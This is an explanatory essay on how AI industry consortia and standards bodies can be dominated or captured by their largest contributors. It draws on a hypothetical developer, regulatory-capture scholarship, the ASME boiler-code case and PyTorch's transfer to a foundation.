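# How AI consortia can stop their largest contributors from taking control

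## How AI consortia are built and who pays for them

An AI consortium is a group of organizations that pool resources to build a technology or write a standard, and make decisions jointly. Most members are companies, often direct competitors, but government agencies, universities and non-profits also join. They cooperate because some things have little value when one company makes them alone. A protocol for connecting AI models to other software is useful only if rival companies adopt it, and a safety test that a developer wrote for its own models persuades few outsiders.

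Members share the decisions, but a few of them usually supply most of the money, staff, code or computing power. A dominant contributor is a member that contributes so much that the consortium would struggle without it, and it can use this dependence to get its way. Consortia have tried to prevent this with rules such as caps on votes, limits on how many seats one employer may hold, and independent boards. Whether such a rule can work depends on where in the consortium people actually make decisions, and whose money and staff they rely on to make them.

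### Four kinds of joint effort

An open-source foundation manages software and specifications that anyone may use and modify. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many such projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to manage shared infrastructure for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had 305 members by October 2026.

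A formal standards committee follows the procedures of an official standards organization, and its standards can carry legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European Union's three recognized standards organizations, run a joint committee, JTC 21, that writes standards for the EU AI Act. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). When the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching parts of the law. The Commission did this in October 2026 for a standard on quality management in high-risk AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

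In an industry safety body, companies write safety rules for themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that polices US brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organization is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor.

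A joint project to build an AI model would pool money, chips and researchers. The most ambitious version, an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), exists only as proposals. One of them, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

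### What members contribute

Fees are the easiest contribution to see, though often not the hardest to replace. Members put in at least six different things:

- Fees. Many consortia offer membership in tiers, each tier being a class of membership with its own fee and its own rights to seats and votes. The Agentic AI Foundation has Platinum, Gold, Silver and Associate members.
- Employees' time. Somebody has to write the drafts, review the code and sit through the meetings, and that person's employer normally pays the salary. The commitment can be long. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to cut that to four. Governments lend expertise as well: in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026),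 Britain's AI testing body offers an industry-wide standards effort what it has learned from three years of testing frontier models, the most capable ones of their day.
- Code and specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation opened with three donated projects. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data; the payments company Block gave goose, a framework for running agents; and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a standard format for project instructions that coding agents read.
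- Data. For a model this means training material. For a safety body it means test questions and records of accidents, and the records of what went wrong inside a laboratory are in that laboratory's hands.
- Computing power. Training a large model takes a great deal of it, and so does testing one thoroughly.
- Model access. Nobody outside the developer can examine an unreleased model until the developer lets them in. Access also comes in degrees, from a chat window, through a version with its safeguards switched off, to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

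### Why the shares are so unequal

Developers pay for AI consortia partly because testing is expensive. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organization that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him arguing that the money would have to be substantial and would probably come mostly from industry, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Hassabis heads one of the likely funders, so he is not neutral about who should pay, but his reasoning applies to any body that tests at scale. Few organizations can afford both the staff and the computing power, and most of those that can are the developers whose models need testing.

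Incentives can also lead the largest member to pay for shared work. Suppose a shared testing tool costs $10 million to build, and is worth $40 million to one large developer and $100,000 to each of 200 small firms. The large developer gains even if it pays the entire bill. Each small firm would gain from paying an equal share, about $50,000, but it gains twice as much by using the tool without paying. So the large developer pays, and the small firms use the tool for free. This can happen without anyone scheming, and the small firms may be content until they disagree with the large developer about what the tool should do.

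Many shared AI projects begin inside one company. MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, which released it publicly in November 2024. When Anthropic donated it thirteen months later, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available through the protocol. Such a donor brings both the code and the engineers who understand it best. The foundation has continued to accept projects of this kind since its launch. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) describes one of the October 2026 additions, Open Responses, as an OpenAI contribution whose design draws on OpenAI's own programming interface.

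New members do not necessarily even this out. The Agentic AI Foundation started with eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists all 43 newcomers, including the US Army and Consumer Reports, in the Gold, Silver and Associate tiers. The October announcement also lists no new Platinum members. A membership list is a crude measure, because it shows who pays at which level but very little about who writes the code.

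Some of the six contributions are also harder to replace than others. If a member stops paying its fee, the others can make up the difference or cut the budget. If it withdraws its engineers, their replacements need months to learn the code. But if a developer withholds access to its unreleased model, no other member can provide it. AI consortia depend on such irreplaceable contributions more than most technical bodies do, so their dominant contributor may not be the member that pays the most.

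### Who decides what

Most consortia split their decisions among four layers. The names vary, and small bodies merge some of them.

| Layer | What it controls | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | The budget, policies and officers | Representatives of members, sometimes with outsiders |
| Technical committee | What goes into the shared software, model or standard, or which projects the consortium admits | Engineers and other experts, mostly on members' payrolls |
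| Maintainers | Each individual change to a shared code base or specification, which they may accept or reject | Experienced contributors, often employees of the company that started the project |
| Paid staff | Calendars, agendas, contracts, records and daily operations | The consortium's own employees, or people on loan from a member |

In an open-source foundation, the governing board normally stays out of technical choices, and each project's maintainers decide what goes into it. The nearest equivalent to maintainers in a formal standards committee is the working group, with its chair and editor, which drafts a text before the wider committee votes on it. JTC 21 is a technical committee of this kind, with working groups below it and the governing bodies of CEN and CENELEC above. Outsiders can find it hard to follow how a draft takes shape. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency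 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about this.

The planned Standards Authority has not yet settled its organizational structure. In September 2026, its working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not decided who could become a member, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

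Formal rank is a poor guide to influence in AI consortia. A board that meets a few times a year sees a proposal after staff have scheduled it and engineers have written it. By then, many of the choices in it look like technical details.

### One safety test, from proposal to enforcement

A hypothetical consortium of 60 members sets safety tests for frontier models. One member, an AI developer called Larkspur, pays 30% of the budget, employs five of the nine maintainers and lends most of the computing power. Someone proposes a new test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. A developer whose model succeeds must add safeguards before releasing it. The proposal comes to a vote three times, at steps 3, 4 and 7 below, but Larkspur has a chance to steer it at every step. It could do so without acting in bad faith, since its engineers might just prefer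 the methods they know.

1. Somebody writes the first draft. A university group could sketch the idea on a page, but a usable draft takes months of work. Larkspur already runs a test like this on its own models, so its engineers submit that one, complete with documentation. From then on the other members argue about amendments to Larkspur's text, and an entirely different design has to come from someone with months to spare.

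2. The paid staff put the draft on the calendar. They choose the length of the comment period and the experts they invite. Three weeks is plenty for a company with full-time standards staff and very little for a volunteer. Larkspur can steer here if it has lent the consortium the employee who runs the process. It may not even have to ask, if the executive director is worried about whether Larkspur will renew its membership.

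3. The governing board votes on money and scope. Scope means deciding which models must take the test, and a threshold can catch a competitor or miss it. (The question is a live one for the Standards Authority: as 李 reports, its founders do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to fall within the first round of evaluations.) Larkspur's representative has a vote on this. Larkspur can also offer extra money for this test and none for a rival proposal, which leaves the board free to choose and makes one of the choices much cheaper.

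4. The technical committee votes on the content, including how many attempts a model gets. This sounds minor. Suppose a model breaks in on 10% of its attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that the test catches it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which comes to 10% for a single attempt, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Larkspur can argue for a single attempt on the honest ground that runs are expensive, and since it supplies the machines, the committee will listen. It may also be the only member with trial results from a strong model, in which case the committee sets the pass mark using Larkspur's data.

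5. The maintainers turn the text into a working program. They settle what the committee left open, such as the time limit and the tools the model may use. An outside researcher finds that models often need eight hours to get in, and submits a change to raise the limit from two. Larkspur's five maintainers can reject the change, or they can leave it unreviewed for half a year, which has the same effect and attracts less notice.

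6. The staff run the test, if the consortium does its own testing at all; the founders of the Standards Authority have not decided whether theirs will. For each of its own models Larkspur chooses when to hand over access, which version to provide and whether the safeguards are off. A model that arrives four days before its release date gets four days of testing. Larkspur can also ration the computing power it lends, including for tests of other companies' models.

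7. The governing board votes on the finished test. It sets the date on which the test becomes binding, the exemptions, and the penalty for releasing a model that fails. Larkspur can vote for a start date six months away and release its next model in the meantime. It can also let the other members know that it will leave if they pick an earlier date, and take 30% of the budget and most of the computing power with it.

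## What counts as capture, and what is only influence

Larkspur, the hypothetical developer that supplies 30% of the budget and five of the nine maintainers, could steer the new safety test at every step, but that alone would not mean it had captured the consortium. Members join to influence one another, and engineers who have run a test for years should have more say in its design than people who never have.

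Capture occurs when one member or group causes a lasting shift in a body's decisions, away from the body's stated purpose and towards its own interest. Several common situations do not meet this definition. If Larkspur's design wins because it catches more dangerous models than any other, that is leadership based on expertise, since the consortium exists to catch such models. If Larkspur accepts an early start date in return for a cheaper test, that is ordinary bargaining, as long as the test still works. One bad decision that the members correct a year later is a mistake. A consortium that has run out of money may drift in a way that suits its largest member, even though that member did nothing to cause the drift.

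This definition leaves out motive. Suppose Larkspur's engineers sincerely believe that one attempt per model is enough, and use their position to hold the consortium to that rule for five years. Most models that break in only occasionally would go undetected, and the engineers' sincerity would not reduce that risk. Other definitions are stricter about motive.

### What an accuser has to prove

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) gives an influential definition of capture for government regulators. As quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, it requires that regulation move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." An accuser therefore has to show what the public interest required, that regulation departed from it more than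 once in the industry's favor, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

Establishing the public interest is hard. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an economics publication, that one could infer it from the statutes that legislators have passed. The nearest equivalent in a consortium is its charter, but a charter is a weak guide if the dominant contributor helped write it. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, describes the same problem in government: if lawmakers build an industry's wishes into an agency's mandate, an agency that favors the industry is only carrying out its instructions. Likewise, if developers set up a safety body purely to exchange good practice among themselves, critics can't accuse them of diverting it when it publishes no test results, and would have to object to the charter instead.

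Carpenter and Moss also think that people diagnose capture far too easily. In one of their examples, an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney argued that the commission regulating the railroads would be useful to them because it would come to see things their way as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission later decided. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter call capture "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a finding of capture on one issue may not apply to everything else a body does.

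The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves US national standards that other organizations write, forbids dominance. Its rules, as described in an appeal decision (ANSI, 2026), apply to a party that holds or uses a commanding influence over the process because it has more leverage, strength or representatives than the others. This influence counts as dominance only if it shuts out "fair and equitable consideration" of other participants' views. The dominant party can be a person, an organization or an interest category, meaning a class of participants with a similar stake.

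This definition covers only the process, so a dominated committee could write an excellent standard and still have broken the rule. The relevant evidence is therefore who controlled the drafts and the agenda, and what happened to objections. ANSI does not require anyone to look for dominance until a directly affected party alleges it in writing. The organization that writes the standard must then investigate and record what it found.

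The 2026 appeal concerned training for forensic document examiners, who judge such things as whether a signature is genuine. In January 2024, the examiner Andrew Sulner and six others complained that people who had trained full-time dominated the committee. He argued that these members had removed a long-standing option to train part-time over four years. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026), which sponsored the standard, denied any domination and pointed to two earlier appeal panels that had agreed with it. But it could not produce any record of anyone investigating the complaint, and for that reason alone the ANSI panel reversed the standard's approval. The panel took no position on whether Sulner was right about the dominance. A claim of dominance can therefore stop a standard before anyone has proved the claim, so the rule is useful as an early check, but the outcome of such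 an appeal is poor evidence of capture.

Work on AI has mostly gone back to the word capture, with a looser test than Carpenter and Moss's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), count a case as capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. Lobbying that fails or leads to a good law is therefore not capture. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI showed capture at that time, though many were worried about the industry's influence. The public-interest part of the test is hard to apply, since the experts named 14 different goals when asked what regulation should achieve.

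Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a much broader view of capture. They list 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, bribery, private meetings and event sponsorship. In 100 news articles about AI regulation, they found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

Those figures come from a selected set of articles, so they do not show that capture is present in 89% of AI policymaking. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the rest were Reuters reports from around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Labeling the articles also took judgment. Two people read each one separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then discussed their differences and agreed on a final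 set. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. Their taxonomy therefore works better as a list of places to look for capture. By Wei and colleagues' standard, an article about lobbying is evidence only of influence until someone traces the lobbying's effect on a decision.

Dominance is usually easier to prove in a consortium than capture, because minutes and drafts can show whether other members got a fair hearing. Proving capture takes longer because it requires a series of decisions and some way to judge them against the consortium's purpose.

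### One member or all of them

A consortium can be captured by a whole industry, which is what Carpenter and Moss had in mind, or by a single powerful member. Birhane and colleagues distinguish between a company that uses a monopoly to dictate how things are done and a group of companies that does so through a consortium that excludes other stakeholders. Collective capture is capture by the member companies as a group, at the expense of outsiders, even when no single company dominates.

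A rule that stops one member from controlling a consortium may do nothing to stop several members with a shared interest. Imagine a safety body set up to warn the public about dangerous models. One developer, Larkspur, holds 55 of the 100 votes, four other developers hold 5 each, and 25 universities and consumer groups hold 1 each. Larkspur can pass any decision alone, so the members agree that nobody may cast more than 10 votes. That leaves 55 votes in total, with 28 needed for a majority, so Larkspur needs 18 votes from other members. Then someone proposes keeping failed test results secret for a year. All five developers vote for the proposal, and it passes by 30 votes to 25 even though every university and consumer group votes against it.

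Developers don't need to conspire, since each has its own reasons to prefer secrecy. But they don't agree about everything, so a common interest has to be shown case by case. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five AI companies and finds sharp differences. Anthropic wants a government agency that can block a dangerous release. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejects any review before release. Companies that disagree this much about who should approve a model might still vote together to keep its failures quiet. Showing collective capture would require evidence that they voted together on a particular question, that their combined weight decided it, and that the decision went against the consortium's purpose.

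### The boiler letter

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court examined an unusually well-documented case of a company using a standards body against a competitor. The society, known as ASME, is a non-profit that then had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 codes and standards. Its boiler code was nominally advisory, but 46 US states had adopted it.

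The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer firm, sold a version with a time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, which had been buying from M&M.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurance company. The two men met with other M&M officials and agreed to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question and worded it to draw a negative answer.

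Another M&M vice president signed the letter and sent it to W. Bradford Hoyt, a full-time ASME employee who served as secretary of the main boiler committee. Hoyt followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee and had helped write the question. ASME's procedures let a chairman answer without consulting his subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial, and Hardin did so. He wrote that with a time delay there could be no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was bad engineering, because a manufacturer could mount the device high enough for the delay to end before the water fell that low. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME's letterhead in April 1971.

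M&M then told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel heard about the reply months later from a former customer and complained. James had become the subcommittee's chairman by the time it considered the complaint in May 1972. In its next letter, ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but included a warning paragraph that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After *The Wall Street Journal* covered the affair in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that everyone had behaved properly, without discovering James's part in the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold, for salvage value, everything it owned except the lawsuit.

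M&M and Hardin's employer settled, leaving ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should not be liable for what James and Hardin did unless it had approved their conduct or they had been trying to benefit ASME. The court disagreed, six to three. The majority relied on apparent authority, a rule that makes an organization liable for people who appear to outsiders to be speaking for it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, whatever Hardin's private reasons for writing it. Only ASME could supervise all of its committees, and the majority also thought that ASME's proposed rule would let a society escape liability by taking care not to learn what its committees were doing.

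Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that the penalty fell on the wrong party. The trial court had awarded over $7 million against ASME (an appeals court later ordered a new calculation), while M&M had settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. His complaint is fair, but ASME's response to the affair supports the majority's view that ASME could prevent a repeat. It later began publishing every written technical inquiry about its codes with its reply, which let other engineers spot mistakes. The court left room for honest error by not ruling on good-faith interpretations with reasonable support in health or safety.

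The episode fits ANSI's definition of dominance closely, because two men used their posts to settle a question before the rest of the subcommittee could consider it. Whether M&M had captured the subcommittee in the lasting sense is less certain, because the letter and its aftermath concern a single dispute. The best evidence of lasting capture is a 1973 recommendation in which an M&M executive urged the company to keep James on. The executive credited M&M's success largely to James's skill in getting code-writing bodies to favor its products, called this a "planned strategy", and cited a market share of more than 70%. The recommendation is strong evidence of intent, but as proof of results it has the same weakness as Olney's letter, because the writer had a reason to exaggerate. Establishing how often M&M got its way would require a review of the subcommittee's other decisions.

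M&M did all this with one vice president in the right post and a cooperative chairman from another company. Counting the subcommittee's members by employer would not have revealed the problem. A count can also suggest capture where there is none, because people from competing companies may spend their time blocking one another. The number of company employees on JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, shows who is in a position to influence the standards, but not what they did there. A sudden rise in one member's numbers before a vote is more suspicious, because it may be vote packing, the recruitment of new voters to win a particular decision.

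Any count also depends on how people are categorized. In the forensic dispute, the committee's categories ignored how an examiner had trained, which to Sulner was the difference that mattered. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) notes that standards bodies have no generally accepted definition of balance. ANSI's panel pointed out that one party can dominate a committee even when the numbers are balanced.

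### A member that wins every vote

Shapiro would find it suspicious if Larkspur had won all 40 votes in which it took a side. He proposes to presume capture when a government agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favor, unless the agency or the companies can show that those policies were the best available. He reasons that safety laws usually aim for as much protection as is reasonable, while companies want as little regulation as possible. This reasoning applies well to a safety consortium in which Larkspur has to take the tests it votes on, but poorly to a body that looks after a shared protocol, because the company that donated the protocol mostly wants it to work, as other users do.

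Even in the safety consortium, 40 wins out of 40 would not by itself show much about whether Larkspur had captured it. Suppose 36 of the votes were on matters like file formats, where the best choice for the consortium also suited Larkspur. Larkspur would win all 36 whether it had captured the consortium or just made excellent proposals. In the other four, a stricter test would have caught more dangerous models but delayed Larkspur's next release. If Larkspur wins on merit, it should have lost most of those four, so winning them all would be serious evidence of capture.

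Someone outside the committee that chose between the proposals should judge which were better. Outside experts could compare the drafts without knowing who wrote them. Better still, the staff could run both versions of a test on the same models and count how many dangerous ones each version catches. The investigators would also need to see the proposals that never reached a vote, because a member can win every vote on its proposals by withdrawing the ones it expects to lose.

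If Larkspur's winning proposals hold up under scrutiny, it has not captured the consortium, even if its record irritates the other members. But it may still have dominated the process. For example, its design may have been the best only because it refused to share data that its rivals needed to improve theirs. The consortium would then be right to choose that design, but the other members could still fairly complain that Larkspur had withheld the data.

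### A member that never votes

Now suppose Larkspur abstains every time. The minutes record no objections or threats. Yet the staff drop a proposal for thirty attempts per model because they assume Larkspur would oppose it, and a university group rewrites its draft to resemble Larkspur's own test before showing it to anyone.

The definitions give different answers here. Carpenter and Moss require intent and action, and Larkspur has done nothing that anyone can point to. Birhane and colleagues faced a similar question when one of their readers classed a partnership between the AI company Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of the government. They dropped the label because they decided that only explicit threats should count. ANSI's wording is broader, because it covers holding a position of dominant influence as well as exercising it. Under that wording, a member could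 in principle dominate without acting, if it were so important that others avoided upsetting it and other viewpoints lost their fair hearing as a result.

Votes are the wrong evidence in such a case, and researchers have tried other kinds. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI, with 21 witnesses, for assumptions that everyone seemed to share. It draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who wrote about power that shapes what people believe their interests to be. Larkspur's case is a little easier to investigate because the staff and the university group know what they would have preferred. Their earlier drafts and emails should show what they gave up.

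To call this capture, one would have to show that people repeatedly abandoned proposals that served the consortium's purpose better, and that they did so because of Larkspur. The staff may instead have dropped the idea because thirty attempts cost more than one and nobody could pay for them. If another member took over Larkspur's share of the budget without increasing it, and the proposal came back within a month, then cost was probably not the reason.

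For this to count as capture, Larkspur must also have caused the fear. It may have cut its contribution two years earlier after losing a vote, or its representative may have dropped a hint to the executive director over lunch. If the staff are nervous only because Larkspur is their largest funder, it has not captured the consortium, although the decisions may be just as bad. Capping Larkspur's votes would change nothing in either case, because it is not using them.

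## Should those who contribute more decide more?

Larkspur could reply that a cap on its votes would be unfair as well as ineffective. It pays 30% of the consortium's budget, while the other 59 members pay a little over 1% each on average, so equal votes would let the other members decide how to spend Larkspur's money. Shareholders in a company vote in proportion to their shares, and few people object to that.

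The argument for giving large contributors more control goes roughly like this:

1. The project needs its largest contributors.
2. They will not contribute unless they get control to match.
3. The members with the most at stake decide most carefully.
4. So control should follow contribution.

Each premise is true in some consortia, but the evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than that members should get votes in proportion to what they contribute. Most of that evidence comes from open-source software, where public records show who contributed what.

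### How much a project depends on one contributor

Some projects depend on one company. PyTorch, the most popular software for building and training neural networks, began inside Meta. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, found that Meta's employees made 71% of PyTorch's commits, or batches of code changes, between its public release in 2017 and 2024. Another company, Rackspace, launched a networking project called quark within OpenStack, a family of open-source projects for running cloud data centers. According to Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, quark became inactive after Rackspace withdrew.

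A dominant contributor can also cause trouble without leaving. In February 2024 Buoyant, the company behind the networking software Linkerd, stopped providing stable releases through the open-source project. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026) points out that anyone who needed a reliable version then had to rely on Buoyant's commercial product.

But a project can need companies without needing any particular one. *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,322 companies that worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, between 2005 and 2023. About 12% of the companies stopped contributing each year, and one in six of those had ranked among the top fifth by number of commits. The kernel survived these losses because hundreds of other companies were working on it.

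So a project's need for its largest contributor depends partly on how many others it has attracted. If it responds to that need by giving the contributor more control, and this deters the others, it will need the contributor even more.

### Why the largest member may pay anyway

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives a general theory of why the largest member may pay for shared work alone, like the large developer with the $10 million testing tool. Olson and Zeckhauser wanted to explain why NATO's larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defense than the smaller ones did.

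They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose each unit of defense costs 45 and protects both countries, whichever one pays for it.

| Unit of defense | Value to Big Atlantis | Value to Little Atlantis | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 2nd | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 3rd | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 4th | 40 | 20 | 60 |
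| 5th | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If each acted alone, Big Atlantis would buy three units and Little Atlantis would buy one. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis benefits from Big Atlantis's three units for free. A fourth unit would cost Little Atlantis 45 and bring it only 20, so it buys nothing. Big Atlantis therefore gets two-thirds of the total benefit (240 out of 360) but pays the whole bill. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

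The alliance also ends up with too little defense. The fourth unit is worth 60 to the two countries together, which is more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone. Each ally stops buying when the next unit is worth less to it than the unit costs, but the alliance would gain by continuing until the next unit's value to both allies combined falls below its cost.

Real alliances are less lopsided than this, partly because a country that already spends heavily on defense is less willing to give up more of everything else. But the pattern did appear in NATO's figures for 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defense was 0.49 (a value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy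 and a share of 7.7%. Such cases are consistent with the theory, because a country will spend more on forces that also serve its own separate aims. Olson and Zeckhauser give the example of Portugal's fight against the independence movement in Angola.

A developer that badly wants a common protocol may pay for most of it even if it has only one vote, like every other member. Its threat to stop paying may also be weaker than it sounds. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that the large member has more to lose than anyone else if its contribution disappears.

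There are good reasons to apply the theory of collective action cautiously. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, found that the model had lost its power to predict contributions to international organizations by the 1970s. However, Zeckhauser, looking back on the theory, maintains that its central point has held up widely, and cites Saudi Arabia's disproportionately deep production cuts in the oil cartel OPEC.

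The NATO figures also can't show that the United States would have paid as much if it had no more influence than Luxembourg. Olson and Zeckhauser concede in a footnote that some allies may supply extra forces in return for more say over policy. An ally that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more, and so contributes even more. If the other members of a consortium changed a shared test so that Larkspur had no use for it, the theory would predict that Larkspur would pay less.

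The theory also works best for things that everyone can use once they exist, such as a published safety test. A trained AI model is different because its developer can keep the weights to itself. A company that can build a model alone and keep all the profits has much less reason to pay for a shared one.

### When small members spend a large member's money

Larkspur might have the opposite worry, that members who pay very little will vote for expensive things. Suppose someone proposes a $50 million testing center. Larkspur would pay 30% of that, or $15 million, and the other 59 members would pay about $590,000 each. The center is worth $700,000 to each of them and $2 million to Larkspur. All 59 vote in favor, since each comes out about $107,000 ahead. But the center's total value to members is $43.3 million, which is $6.7 million less than it costs, and Larkspur loses $13 million.

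This is a weakness of equal votes, but the consortium could fix it without giving Larkspur more control over anything else. Olson and Zeckhauser propose dividing the cost of each addition in the same proportions as its benefits. If Big Atlantis pays 30 of the 45 for each unit and Little Atlantis pays 15, both want four units, which is also the best number for the alliance. For the testing center, a member that expected 5% of the benefit would pay 5% of the cost. Every member would then lose money on the center and vote against it.

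NATO had such an arrangement for its shared pipelines and supply depots, with members negotiating what percentage each would pay. Countries with larger economies tended to pay a smaller share of their income, the reverse of the usual pattern (the rank correlation was −0.54). The sharing rule was probably not the only cause. The facilities were all in continental Europe, so many of the smaller members also gained foreign currency and, eventually, the facilities themselves.

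Matching costs to benefits is harder in practice, because a member can pretend not to care about the project to lower its bill. A cruder safeguard is to require both an ordinary majority and the members who will pay most of the bill to approve large budgets. Larkspur could then block the testing center, but it would have no extra say over how difficult the tests are.

### What happened at PyTorch

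The best evidence on whether companies demand control in return for contributions is Meta's decision to give up some of its control over PyTorch. In September 2022 Meta transferred the project to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) listed a governing board with representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, as well as Meta. The transfer changed only who could decide PyTorch's future, because the code had been open source almost from the beginning and people could use and modify it as before.

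Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and recorded the months in which each of them made a commit. They identified employers from email addresses and online profiles, and used people with no known company as a comparison group. They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period, because some companies had probably already heard about the plan. Their regression tables imply the following chances that a contributor was active in any given month:

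| Contributor's employer | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| All other companies | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Chip makers only | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other companies except chip makers | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Yue and Nagle describe the increases as 25.7% for outside companies and 47.1% for chip makers. These percentages look small next to the table because they divide by the later level of activity instead of the starting level. After the transition, the increase is statistically significant for chip makers but not for outside companies as a group. Meta's employees, who did most of the work, contributed less than they had at their peak, so the project's total activity barely rose.

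Meta's sole control of PyTorch was a particular risk for chip makers. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its own chips, and that code is useless for anything else. Meta could have dropped support for a chip after the manufacturer had done this work, a risk economists call hold-up. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear because it relies on the same general interface as everyone else.

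The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have produced a similar pattern, so Yue and Nagle also looked at TensorFlow, Google's competing software. Chip makers did not increase their work on TensorFlow relative to other companies, which makes the boom an unlikely explanation.

These results support part of the case for contribution-based control, since companies do hold back contributions when they fear what another company might do with the project. But in PyTorch's case, the company they feared was Meta, the largest contributor. If PyTorch had allocated control by commits, Meta would have kept it, and the chip makers would have had the same reason to stay away.

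The chip makers also didn't need much control of their own. Yue and Nagle found that the increase came mainly from chip makers without a seat on the first board. Intel and Apple contributed more during this period without a seat, while Nvidia had one and contributed less. But Google, which had a seat and makes its own AI chips, also contributed more, and Intel may have been working towards the seat it got in October 2023. Still, most of these companies seem to have wanted an assurance that no competitor could shut them out, and a consortium can offer that without giving out votes in proportion to work.

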